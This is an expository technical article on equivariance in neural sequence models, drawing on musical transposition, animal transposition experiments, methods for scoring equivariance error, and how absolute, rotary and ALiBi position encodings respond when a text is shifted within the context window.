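# Equivariance and relational representations in neural sequence models

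## Absolute values, relations and the idea of equivariance

One can describe a sequence by the values of its elements or by the relations between them. For example, the melody C, E, G is 60, 64, 67 in MIDI, a standard that numbers pitches by semitone. Moving it up two semitones gives D, F♯, A, or 62, 66, 69. Every pitch has changed, but the intervals are still four semitones up and then three, and most people would call it the same tune. Researchers who study neural sequence models (programs that read a series of words, notes or numbers and predict what follows) want to know which description a given model uses. Their main method is to change the values while keeping the relations, as with the melody, and observe the effect on the model's output and internal activity.

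The list 60, 64, 67 is an *absolute code*, an internal representation that depends on which particular values, tokens or positions occur. The list +4, +3 is a *relational code*, which depends only on relations between elements, such as intervals, order or sameness. Lattner, Grachten and Widmer (2018) note in *Learning Transposition-Invariant Interval Features from Symbolic Music and Audio* that listeners commonly perceive and memorise melodies as intervals, or just as a pattern of ups and downs, more than as a series of absolute pitches. For a single melodic line, computing the relational code takes one subtraction per note. When several voices sound together, the intervals depend on which note follows which, and that is often unclear. The relational code also omits the key, which a singer needs in order to come in on the right note.

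Two tasks on the same melody make different demands. Suppose a system has to name the tune. Its answer should be the same for 60, 64, 67 and for 62, 66, 69. This is *invariance*: the output stays the same when the input is transformed. Now suppose the system has to predict the next note, and that after 60, 64, 67 it gives 72, the C above. After 62, 66, 69 the corresponding answer is 74. A system that still gave 72 would be invariant, and it would be wrong. Prediction calls for *equivariance*, where the output changes in the way that corresponds to the change of the input:

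f(Tx) = T′f(x)

Here x is the input, f the system, T the change made to the input and T′ the matching change of the output. Guo and Dixon (2026), in *Equivariant Music Transformer*, define equivariance in this form and also use a shift of two semitones as their example, which should move the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next pitches up by two. T and T′ have separate symbols because they can act on different kinds of thing. In this example, T moves the notes of a melody, while T′ moves a probability distribution along the pitch axis. If T′ does nothing, the equation reduces to invariance.

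Any single-pitch predictor that is equivariant to all shifts behaves like a relational rule for the size of the next step, added to the last input pitch. To see why, let f output a single pitch and satisfy f(x + c) = f(x) + c for every shift c, and define g(x) = f(x) − x_last, where x_last is the last pitch of the input. Shifting the input by c adds c to both terms, so g doesn't change. It can therefore depend only on the intervals between the input pitches. In the example, g is +5 and x_last is 67 or 69.

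### Groups of transformations

A shift of three semitones followed by a shift of two is a shift of five, and a shift down undoes a shift up by the same amount. These shifts form a *transformation group*, a set of transformations in which composing any two members gives another member and some member undoes each one. Doing nothing also counts as a member. Three such groups cover most of the experiments on sequence models.

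Shifts of position move a whole passage along the sequence, for example from positions 1–3 to positions 11–13, and preserve order and distance. Shifts of value add a constant to every element, as in the melody, and preserve differences. Permutations of symbols replace each symbol with another throughout. If A becomes C, B becomes A and C becomes B, then A B A turns into C A C. This doesn't preserve any distance between symbol values, only the fact that the first and last symbols match and the middle one differs.

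A system that is exactly equivariant to a shift of one semitone on every input is also equivariant to a shift of two, because f(TTx) = T′f(Tx) = T′T′f(x), and the same argument extends to any larger shift in that direction. Real models satisfy the equation only roughly, and the small errors can accumulate with each step, which is one reason to measure large shifts directly. MIDI pitches stop at 127, and shifting down cannot restore a melody that was pushed past the top, so the shifts form a group only on an idealised keyboard without ends.

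None of these groups is right for every task. Adding 10 to each term of the series 2, 4, 8 gives 12, 14, 18, which no longer doubles, so a system need not continue the second series as it continued the first. The change must be an *admissible transformation*, one that preserves every relation on which the correct answer depends. Evaluators must decide which transformations are admissible before they score any answers.

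### What a neural sequence model computes

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. A sequence model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in text, and notes or attributes of notes in music. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and a table maps that number to a vector, the token's *embedding*. In the models that Guo and Dixon train, these vectors have 768 entries.

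The token number is only an index into the embedding table. Before training, the vectors for pitches 60 and 62 are usually random, so nothing marks them as neighbours, and transposing a melody only swaps some arbitrary symbols for others. Unless the designer builds musical distance into the embeddings, only training can arrange the vectors so that the step from 60 to 64 resembles the step from 62 to 66. An ordinary sequence model therefore starts from an absolute code and has to compute any relations it uses.

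In *next-token prediction*, the usual training task, the model reads the sequence up to some point and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The objective has no term for intervals or sameness, so training favors a relational rule only to the extent that it improves predictions, and the same is true of memorizing particular passages.

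Two designs carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A *recurrent network* reads one token at a time and uses it to update a single vector, the *hidden state*. This vector has to hold everything the network will need later, such as which symbol came first in A B A. A *transformer*, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a vector for every token and uses *attention* to pass information from earlier positions to later ones. Each position has a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. A position's query is multiplied with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, and the products are scaled and normalised to add up to one. The position then receives the average of the corresponding values, weighted by these numbers. Since a query-key product can be large when two tokens are alike, attention is a natural way to test whether tokens are the same. The products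 alone contain no information about where a token stands, so transformers usually also receive a *position encoding*, which gives either the token's index or its distance from other tokens.

A transformer stacks many such layers, alternating attention with small networks that process each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the *residual stream*, instead of replacing it. The sum starts as the embedding, and the model computes its prediction from the final value. The same vector can therefore hold both an absolute code and a relational one, so a model need not use only one of them.

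### Transposition in animals and people

Psychologists studied the same problem long before neural networks existed. Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, published experiments with chimpanzees and hens in a German monograph, Köhler (1918), *Nachweis einfacher Strukturfunktionen beim Schimpansen und beim Haushuhn* (roughly, "demonstration of simple structural functions in the chimpanzee and the domestic hen"). The encyclopedia article *Köhler, Wolfgang* describes how a hen saw two gray samples, a lighter one, A, and a darker one, B, and learned to respond to B. Köhler then offered B together with a still darker gray, C. A hen that had learned to choose a particular shade should stay with B, while one that had learned to choose the darker sample should switch to C. Most hens chose C, and chimpanzees behaved similarly with brightness and size. Psychologists call this transposition,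 after the musical term, and the Gestalt school took it as evidence that animals respond to the structure of a pair rather than to its separate members.

Results for people and melodies are less uniform. In *Scale and Contour*, Dowling (1978) played 21 students pairs of five-note melodies on the piano. The second melody always started on a different note, and the students had to say whether it was the same tune, with the same distances between notes and the same ups and downs. Some of the second melodies were exact transpositions. Others kept the ups and downs but were shifted along the white keys, which changed the interval sizes. In the three-note example, the exact transposition of C, E, G is D, F♯, A, while the version shifted along the white keys is D, F, A, with intervals of +3, +4 instead of +4, +3.

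The students could not tell these two apart. On a measure where guessing gives .50, those with musical training scored .48 and those without scored .49. When the false melody kept the contour (the ups and downs) but left the familiar scale, the trained group scored .79 and the untrained group .59. When the contour differed, both groups scored above .80. Dowling concludes that a listener who hears a short melody once retains its contour and its scale, and does not separately retain the exact intervals. Well-known tunes are different. He cites an experiment in which musically untrained people reproduced the three-note chime of the NBC radio network from new starting pitches with the correct intervals. He also mentions pilot work in which a few professional musicians could tell apart the melodies that the students could not.

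So "relational" covers more than one code. Contour, steps along a scale and intervals in semitones are all relations, but each is preserved under different changes, and a listener can remember the contour without the exact intervals. People also use absolute pitch when it is useful. An earlier experiment in *Contour, Interval, and Pitch Recognition in Memory for Melodies* (Dowling and Fujitani, 1971) used random melodies outside any familiar scale. When the second melody began on the same pitch as the first, listeners easily rejected versions with altered intervals, since some of the pitches were now different. When it began on a different pitch, they could hardly tell an exact transposition from any other melody with the same contour.

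### Relational choices from absolute learning

Köhler's result may not be strong evidence for a relational code, because the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed how an animal that learns only about absolute values could make the same choices. Kuenne (1946), in *Experimental Investigation of the Relation of Language to Transposition Behavior*, explains his theory with squares of different sizes. The animal gets a reward for choosing a square of 160 square centimetres and none for choosing one of 100. Reward creates a tendency to approach 160, and the lack of reward creates a tendency to avoid 100. Both tendencies spread to similar sizes and weaken with distance on a logarithmic scale. A square's pull is the approach tendency minus the avoidance tendency at its size, and the animal chooses whichever of two squares has the stronger pull.

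A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose each size in the table is 1.6 times the one before. Let approach be 10·exp(−n²/4), where n is the number of steps from 160, and let avoidance be 8·exp(−n²/4), where n is the number of steps from 100.

| Size (sq. cm) | 39 | 62 | 100 | 160 | 256 | 409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net pull | −1.9 | −2.6 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

The avoidance around 100 reduces the pull of 160 more than that of 256, and the peak moves to a size the animal has never seen. The animal picks 256 over 160 and 100 over 62, as if it were following the rule "take the bigger one". But the mechanism compares the squares only at the moment of choice, and only by their pulls. With sizes further from 100 and 160, the animal picks the smaller square, choosing 256 over 409 and 39 over 62.

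Spence's theory thus predicts that transposition will weaken as the test pair moves away from the training pair, whereas a general rule about "bigger" should hold at any distance. In the animal studies that Kuenne reviews, rats' and chimpanzees' relational choices of size fell from well above chance towards chance as the distance grew from one step to five. The results for brightness were less clear, since hooded rats' relational choices declined over three steps and then levelled off or rose again. She also points out that earlier experiments with children had used only nearby pairs, on which a child with a verbal rule and a child with Spence's two gradients would choose alike. Those experiments therefore could not have distinguished between the two explanations.

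Psychologists still use the same kind of evidence. According to *Is Generalization General?*, they usually infer generalisation by similarity if responses weaken as stimuli become less like the trained one, and take it as a sign of a relational rule if responses keep increasing beyond the trained stimulus. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* describes a continuing debate about whether animals show even simple relational generalisation. The question is hard to settle partly because a task about relations often lets an animal learn something about the absolute values as well, as *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* notes.

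The same ambiguity arises when a sequence model continues the pitches 60, 64, 67 with 72 and 62, 66, 69 with 74. The model may compute the intervals and add the next one to the last pitch. It may instead have seen the tune in every key during training and stored each version separately, in which case f(Tx) = T′f(x) holds for that tune without a relational code. Or, like Spence's hypothetical animal, it may generalize from particular values just far enough to cover the shifts that investigators tested. Investigators can transform a model's input as far as they like and then inspect and change its activations, whereas Köhler had no such access to the internal states of his hens.

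## How a transformation test is designed and scored

To test a model on the melody 60, 64, 67, the tester first picks a transformation, such as a shift up by two semitones, and checks that it is admissible. The tester then runs the model on the original and shifted melodies to get two probability distributions over the next pitch. The tester shifts the second distribution back down by two semitones and compares it with the first. The difference between them is the *equivariance error*.

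*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) describes one of the simplest scores for plain vector outputs, the squared distance between f(Tx) and T′f(x). This requires knowing T′, which is often impossible for hidden activations, and a wrong guess makes the score misleading. One of the paper's examples is Sobel-X, an image filter that detects left-to-right changes in brightness. Rotating the image by 180 degrees rotates the filter's output and also flips its sign. A tester who expects only the rotation will measure a large error, even though the filter is exactly equivariant to the 180-degree rotation.

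### Which relabelings are admissible

Whether a shift preserves what matters in a melody is partly a musical judgment. For arbitrary symbols there is an exact definition, which Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give in terms of the relations that a task uses. Let V be the vocabulary and let R be the set of token pairs (or longer tuples) that stand in a relevant fixed relation. A relabeling π, which permutes the tokens, is admissible if it never breaks a related pair and never creates a new one:

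Aut(V, R) = {π : w ∈ R if and only if π(w) ∈ R}

Here w is a tuple of tokens, and π(w) is the same tuple after relabeling. These permutations form the *automorphism group* of R.

In one common task, the model reads a series of pairs, then sees the first member of one pair again and must supply the second. After a b … a, the answer is b. Replacing a with u and b with v gives u v … u, and the answer becomes v. The rule "output the token that followed this one last time" solves both versions. The answer doesn't depend on anything outside the sequence, so R is empty and every permutation is admissible.

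Suppose the task is to complete familiar pairs, and R contains salt–pepper and king–queen. If a tester swaps "pepper" and "queen" everywhere but leaves the other two words alone, salt–pepper becomes salt–queen, which is not in R, so the relabeling destroys the task. Also swapping "salt" and "king" preserves the task, because each pair then becomes the other. Of the 24 permutations of these four words, 8 are admissible. With ten such pairs, the share drops to about 1.5 in a billion, so a tester who relabels words at random will almost certainly break the associations.

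A transformation can also produce inputs whose correct output can't be determined from the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives a handwritten digit the same label after a half turn. This is correct for a 0, which is still a 0 when turned, but incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. An upside-down 4 doesn't occur in the data, a case they call extrinsic. A tester who includes such inputs has to choose the expected answer based on assumptions about the task, because no observed example can confirm it.

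### Scoring the comparison

Suppose a model gives pitches 60, 62 and 64 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. When the input pitches are shifted up by 2, the model gives 62, 64 and 66 probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting 2 from each pitch in the second distribution aligns it with the first.

| Next pitch | Original input (p) | Shifted input, moved back (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
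| 62 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how badly q stands in for p. It is zero if the two are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

Exchanging p and q gives 0.092, so a tester has to state the direction. Guo and Dixon put the original distribution first, as here.

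Two other scores use only the ranking. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of test positions at which both distributions have the same most probable token. *Top-k Jaccard overlap* takes the k most probable tokens from each distribution and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. In the example, 60 is the most probable token and 62 the second most probable in both distributions, so both scores are perfect for k = 2, and only the KL divergence reflects the model's lower confidence. Two sets of five that share four tokens have a Jaccard overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, rather than 4/5, because the two sets contain six different tokens in total.

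When a task has right answers, testers can also compare accuracy before and after the transformation. But a model that scores 80 percent on both versions may fail on different items each time, with up to 40 percent of the items changing between right and wrong. Measuring consistency alone is also inadequate, because a model that gives every pitch the same probability has an equivariance error of zero but is useless. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two measures for its small transformers, which classify three-dimensional shapes. These are the accuracy on transformed shapes and the average KL divergence between the class probabilities for the original and transformed versions.

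An average score can also hide errors when a token has several parts. Each event in Guo and Dixon's data has an onset, a pitch, a duration, an instrument and a loudness. Transposition changes the pitch and should leave the other predictions unchanged. A model that predicted the same instrument as before but got the pitches wrong could still get a good average, so Guo and Dixon score the shifted and unshifted attributes separately.

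### Other causes of a high error

A high equivariance error can come from a few poor embeddings rather than from the way a model continues a pattern. Transposing a melody may move it into a key that hardly occurs in the training data, and replacing a word may bring in a token whose embedding is still close to its random starting point. To check for this, a tester can include transformations between equally common inputs, such as from one frequent key to another. If the error remains, rarity can't explain it. Musat and colleagues address the problem during training by repeatedly giving their rare tokens new random embeddings, so the model has to handle unfamiliar vectors from the start.

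Common tokens have the opposite drawback, because a model may answer correctly from memory. In the setup of Musat and colleagues, "Alan" usually precedes "Turing", but in some documents it precedes "Baker". If f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is the share of common-token cases in which the context contradicts the usual association, a model using memory alone gets (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of the cases right, or 81 percent when both shares are 10 percent. The contradictory cases are more informative, since a model that relies on memory will answer "Turing" and one that relies on the context will answer "Baker".

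Shifting values also causes errors at the edges of their range. After a shift of +2 on the MIDI scale, pitches 126 and 127 in the original distribution have no counterpart, and code that wraps around will wrongly use the probabilities of pitches 0 and 1 instead. Guo and Dixon mask the affected entries. Anyone who drops entries should also rescale the rest to sum to one, because the KL divergence can otherwise be negative. Similarly, rotating an image leaves artefacts in the corners that lower accuracy by themselves. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) masks everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) instead reports errors relative to those of a fully invariant network, since even that network shows some error from interpolation.

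Tokenisation can turn one change into several. Some music models use one token for the octave and another for the note name, so moving a C up by two semitones changes one token, while moving a B changes both. Guo and Dixon merged octave and note name into a single pitch token so that they could apply the same shift to inputs and outputs. In text, replacing a one-token word with a three-token word also shifts every later token by two positions. To avoid this, the tester should look for a replacement with the same number of tokens.

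KL divergence also depends on how confident a model is. Suppose two models each reverse their preference between two notes after a shift. One goes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, which gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The other goes from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.99, which gives 4.5 nats. Under top-1 agreement, each reversal counts as one disagreement. This difference can affect comparisons between models of different sizes. Guo and Dixon tested a small and a large version of the Anticipatory Music Transformer, an existing music generator. From the small version to the large one, the KL divergence rose from 0.292 to 0.813, while top-1 agreement fell only from 0.855 to 0.790. More confident predictions may account for part of that rise, though probably not all of it, since the Jaccard overlap fell too. A tester can report the ranking scores next to the KL divergence, or first adjust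 the outputs of both models to the same average confidence.

These scores are hard to interpret without a chance level. Schlesinger and colleagues estimate one by shuffling the pairs, so that the output for each transformed input is compared with the output for a different original. In one comparison, they scored an exactly equivariant filter under the false assumption that its output stays the same when the image rotates. The error was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for shuffled pairs. The score was no better than chance, so it was uninformative. Without the shuffled pairs, a tester might have blamed the filter rather than the assumption.

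### When the best prediction is not equivariant

Even with good controls, the ideal error isn't always zero. A next-token predictor does best if it reproduces the true probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the transformation can change those probabilities. In a corpus of songs, for example, 72 might follow 60, 64, 67 in 80 percent of cases. Five semitones higher, 77 might follow 65, 69, 72 in only 40 percent, because many singers can't reach 77. The best predictor gives 72 and 77 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in these contexts, so its equivariance error is about 0.33 nats, counting all other notes as one outcome. An equivariant predictor has to use the same probability for both. If the two openings are equally common, its best choice is 0.6, which makes its average loss 0.086 nats higher than the best predictor's.

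The general argument starts from the way a sequence model builds up the probability of a whole sequence:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) ⋯ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

For the first factor on the right, equivariance means that a shift leaves the distribution of opening notes unchanged. If every factor is equivariant, shifting the whole sequence changes none of them, so it doesn't change the product. Therefore, if some sequence in the data is more likely than its shifted version, at least one factor is not equivariant, and the best predictor has to reproduce that factor.

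The symmetry may fail only in the first factor. If most tunes in a corpus start on C but all continue by the same interval rules, a perfect predictor breaks the symmetry on the first note and is equivariant from the second note on. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) makes the corresponding point about predicting one variable from another: the relation can be equivariant even if the inputs are not symmetric. If shifts can be any size, the inputs are never symmetric, because no distribution can spread probability evenly over infinitely many pitches.

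For classification, Wang and colleagues calculate the smallest error an invariant model can have. In one example with four inputs, the transformation swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The first two have different labels and occur with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. An invariant classifier must give both the same label, so it misclassifies at least 30 percent of cases.

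Testers can measure the asymmetry of the data before they judge a model. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025, *To Augment or Not to Augment?*) transform a random half of a dataset and train a classifier to tell the transformed examples from the rest. If the data are symmetric, the classifier can only guess. For a single example with r possible versions, of which m occur equally often, the best possible accuracy is 1 − m/(2r). A tune that occurs in only one of twelve keys would give 96 percent, and a tune that occurs in six would give 75 percent. When they applied the test to rotations, they found strong asymmetry in several standard datasets of molecules and three-dimensional shapes.

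A classifier of this kind examines only the inputs. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy, 2024) tests whether the answer changes along with the input, by comparing the real data with randomised copies that have the symmetry by construction. This question is more relevant for a next-token predictor, because it matters little that some keys are more common than others if the continuations follow the same rules in every key. The paper also applies the test to a trained digit classifier.

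Researchers have to determine by experiment how much of a model's equivariance error is justified. Lawrence and colleagues found that equivariant methods helped on some asymmetric datasets but not on others, particularly those where the asymmetry helped predict the label. In Guo and Dixon's experiments, training that reduced the equivariance error also improved prediction on held-out music, so at least that part of the error was not helping the model predict.

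### Familiar and held-out transformations

A transposition test has to use some combinations of tune and key that were left out of training. If the model was trained on a tune in every key tested, the test can't show whether it stored each version separately.

A test can include a range of transformations withheld from training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained their models on small movements, rotations and rescalings of shapes, then tested them on new shapes, first with changes from the same range and then with larger ones. The transformer's invariance extended to the larger changes, but DeepSets, a simpler network for sets of points, did little better than guessing after large movements. Guo and Dixon trained with transpositions of up to 12 semitones and tested with up to 24, but their test pool includes the training shifts, and an average over both can hide a failure on the new ones.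 *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that vision models are less equivariant on test images than on training images, and that the gap grows for images unlike the training data.

The other option is to hold back a combination. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits at eight angles, leaving out only the upright view of one digit, say the 5. The networks were nearly as accurate on new images of the combinations they had seen as on the training set, but all three kinds, including a transformer, were considerably less accurate on the upright 5. More than a thousand passes through the data didn't help.

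Using more angles did help. Perin and Deny argue that these networks generalise by similarity, so they succeed when the rotated copies of a digit lie close together and different digits lie far apart. Spence explained the animals' choice of the larger square in much the same way. An equivalent test for melodies would train a model on many tunes in all twelve keys but leave out the D version of one tune. The model could not then continue that tune correctly in D by recalling a stored copy of that version, though it might still do so through similarity to the C♯ or E♭ version. Leaving out those versions as well would make this less likely.

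## Shifting a text within the context window

A language model reads its input through a *context window*, a fixed number of numbered positions that each hold one token. The sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can occupy positions 1–9, or positions 101–109 if it comes later in a document. "Are" agrees with "keys" in both places, so for most purposes the shift is an admissible transformation (an instruction to repeat the fifth word in the window would be an exception). Shifting a sentence therefore tests the model for invariance, since its prediction for the next word should stay the same.

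A tester can shift the nine-word sentence by giving its words the position numbers 101–109 without adding any text, or by putting a hundred tokens of other text in front of it. Renumbering changes only the position encoding, whereas added text also gives every word more tokens to attend to. Some position encodings make a model exactly invariant to renumbering, but not necessarily to added text.

### Absolute position embeddings

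GPT-2 and many other early transformers have a second table next to the one for tokens, with one learned vector for each position. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, write the model's input at position i as

xᵢ = W[wᵢ] + P[i]

where W[wᵢ] is the embedding of the token and P[i] is the vector for the position. Renumbering by k replaces P[i] with P[i + k]. To see the effect on attention, let a and b be the embeddings of two words at positions m and n, let p_m and p_n be the position vectors, and let M combine the matrices that produce queries and keys. Leaving out scaling, the score is

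(a + p_m)ᵀM(b + p_n) = aᵀMb + aᵀMp_n + p_mᵀMb + p_mᵀMp_n

Only the first term doesn't depend on position. Training could arrange the table so that the other terms depend only on the distance between m and n, but the design doesn't require this, and training adjusts the vectors P[3] and P[103] separately. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that renumbering changes the scores for almost all values of the parameters. The proof doesn't determine how large the change is or whether it affects the model's answer.

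Sinha and colleagues measured the effect on models of the time, using tests that included BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should find the grammatical sentence more probable than the ungrammatical one. GPT-2, OPT and BART did much worse when the sentences started at higher position numbers, but RoBERTa, which learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, did not. GPT-2 gave more than 70 percent of the sentences their highest probability at the unshifted position. The group also tested OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six other tasks, and the larger models were more sensitive to the starting position. The effect was also erratic, since many prompts got their best accuracy at a shifted start.

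One objection is that ordinary training always fills the first position, so a text that starts at position 101 with nothing before it is unfamiliar for reasons that have little to do with distances. Sinha and colleagues found that all the models did better when a special start token kept its usual position while the rest shifted, and also when an end-of-sentence token was placed before the sentence. This suggests that the unfamiliar start matters, but the losses persisted, so it explains only part of them. Keeping the start token in place also increases its distance from the sentence, so that version of the test no longer preserves every distance.

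### Rotary encoding

Relative encodings build distance into the attention score. ALiBi, one of the simplest, subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every position between query and key. *Rotary position embedding* (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, and adds nothing to the embeddings. It has become the dominant choice in open-source language models, according to *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026).

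RoPE groups the d entries of a query or key into d/2 pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. In plane i, it rotates a query at position m by the angle mθᵢ and a key at position n by nθᵢ. The speeds θᵢ range from one radian per position to a tiny fraction of that, so some planes register small distances and others large ones. Let R(m) stand for all the rotations at position m together. The score is then

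(R(m)q)ᵀ(R(n)k) = qᵀR(m)ᵀR(n)k = qᵀR(n − m)k

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it, so R(m)ᵀ = R(−m), and because successive rotations in the same plane add their angles. The score therefore depends on the positions m and n only through n − m.

For example, suppose q and k are both (1, 0) in a single plane with θ = 0.1. A query at position 5 turns by 0.5 radians and a key at position 3 by 0.3 radians, so their dot product is cos 0.2, or about 0.98. At positions 105 and 103, they turn by 10.5 and 10.3 radians. Both vectors have made more than one full turn, but they are still 0.2 radians apart, so their dot product is the same.

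The derivation fails if the model applies another linear map between the rotation and the product. Suppose a map keeps only the first entry of each rotated vector. The score in the example becomes cos 0.5 · cos 0.3, which equals ½(cos 0.2 + cos 0.8), or 0.84. The second cosine depends on the sum of the positions, and at 105 and 103 the score drops to 0.30. Designers who compress keys to save memory must account for this because they rebuild the keys with a linear map. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the latent attention in DeepSeek's models, which leaves the rebuilt keys unrotated. The model instead rotates a small additional key that bypasses the map. The score is the sum of a part that does not depend on position and a part that depends only on distance, so it remains relative.

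If renumbering the positions doesn't change the attention scores, it doesn't change the model's output either. The first layer receives the same embeddings as before and computes the same scores. The *causal mask*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, removes the same scores in both cases. The first layer's output is therefore identical, and by the same reasoning so are the outputs of every later layer and the prediction. A model with random weights also passes this test, so passing it doesn't show what a model has learned.

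### Renumbering current models

Zhang and colleagues ran the test on 33 public models trained only to predict the next token, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. Twelve use absolute embeddings (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), sixteen use RoPE (among them Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2), and five use ALiBi (the BLOOM family). Each model answered 3,000 items on tasks such as copying a list of words, adding two small numbers or looking up a value in a long list. The table shows the change in accuracy when every position number increases by 256.

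| Encoding | Models | 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 12 | loss of 0.13 to 0.52 | large losses remain |
| RoPE | 16 | at most 0.0003 | at most 0.022, one model excluded |
| ALiBi | 5 | at most 0.0003 | loss of 0.007 to 0.033 |

The models with absolute embeddings changed 70 to 100 percent of their answers at this shift. Across all 32-bit tests that preserved distances, the RoPE and ALiBi models changed 40 of 948,000 answers. In a separate test of ordinary text prediction with eight of the models, the most probable next token changed at 14 to 87 percent of positions under absolute embeddings and at no more than 0.038 percent under RoPE. All the RoPE changes occurred where the top tokens were nearly tied.

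Since the RoPE result follows from the algebra, the experiment mainly tests how well real software approximates it. The 16-bit column shows that the number format matters. That format, bf16, keeps only two to three significant digits, and above 1,024 it can represent only every eighth whole number. BLOOM computes its distance penalty from the absolute position of the key. This is mathematically equivalent to using the relative distance, but the rounding error grows with the position. At a shift of 1,024, the BLOOM models lost 0.28 to 0.36 in accuracy, even though their position encoding, ALiBi, is relative.

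Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which the first part of the prompt kept its position numbers and only the rest moved, so that distances between the two parts grew. Accuracy changed by as much as 0.44 when the gap was 64 positions, and the change was statistically significant in 63 of the 64 combinations of RoPE model and shift. The RoPE models therefore do use position, but they depend on distances, which stayed the same in the other tests because the whole prompt was renumbered.

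Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, derive the same invariance by extending transformers to tokens that last for a fraction of a time step. They report that shifting the whole input in time leaves the output unchanged, both in their derivation and in their experiments. Stretching the input does change the output, because each token then lasts longer.

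The position encoding also affects how well a model learns a task in which the same pattern recurs at many positions. Zhang and colleagues trained 54 transformers on written-out searches for solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The same partial search can occur early or late in such a record, depending on how much the solver has already tried. The models formed 27 pairs that differed only in the encoding, and in 25 of them the model with RoPE did better than the one with absolute embeddings. In the setting with the largest variation in position, a large, wide model reached an accuracy of 0.54 with RoPE and 0.42 with absolute embeddings.

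### Adding text in front

When other text precedes a sentence, RoPE still gives any two words of the sentence the same position-dependent rotation. But the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights, now has more scores to normalise. If ℓᵢⱼ is the score between the i-th token and an earlier token j, the weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp(ℓᵢⱼ) / Zᵢ, with Zᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ₁) + … + exp(ℓᵢᵢ)

The causal mask gives Zᵢ i terms. If all scores are equal, each available token gets a weight of 1/5 at the fifth token and 1/100 at the hundredth, even though no score depends on position. The weights change much less in an attention head that concentrates on nearby tokens. If scores fall by 0.5 per position of distance and are otherwise equal, a token's weight on itself is 0.43 at the fifth token and 0.39 at the hundredth, because distant tokens add almost nothing to Zᵢ.

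Stacking layers can also give early tokens more weight. Suppose three tokens pass through two layers in which every token averages over itself and its predecessors. After the first layer, the third token is an equal mixture of all three. After the second, it consists of 61 percent of the first token, 28 percent of the second and 11 percent of the third, because the first token also arrives by way of the other two. In a theoretical analysis, *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between this growing weight of early positions and the bias of relative encodings towards short distances. Trained models usually favour recent tokens instead, which *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces to layer normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. Whichever tendency dominates, the opening words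 of a text can have a different influence at the start of the window than after a hundred other tokens.

The start token is another source of absolute position. Many language models use the same special token at the beginning of every input. Its position is 0, so a word's distance from it equals the word's absolute position, and a relative encoding gives the model access to that distance. Renumbering every position, including the start token's, leaves these distances unchanged, whereas inserting text between the start token and a sentence increases the sentence's distance from the token.

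Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners*, prove that a model can exploit this. Their model, RoMAE, learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, audio and time series. It uses RoPE without a causal mask and can include a learned token at position 0. Suppose a query at position j is the vector ψ before rotation, and the key of the learned token is R(r)ψ for some chosen position r. Their score is

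ψᵀR(r − j)ψ = Σᵢ ‖ψᵢ‖² cos((r − j)θᵢ)

where ψᵢ is the part of ψ in plane i. Every cosine equals 1 when j = r, and the authors show that this is the only maximum. A head with these weights therefore responds most strongly at position r, and several such heads with different values of r could locate any position.

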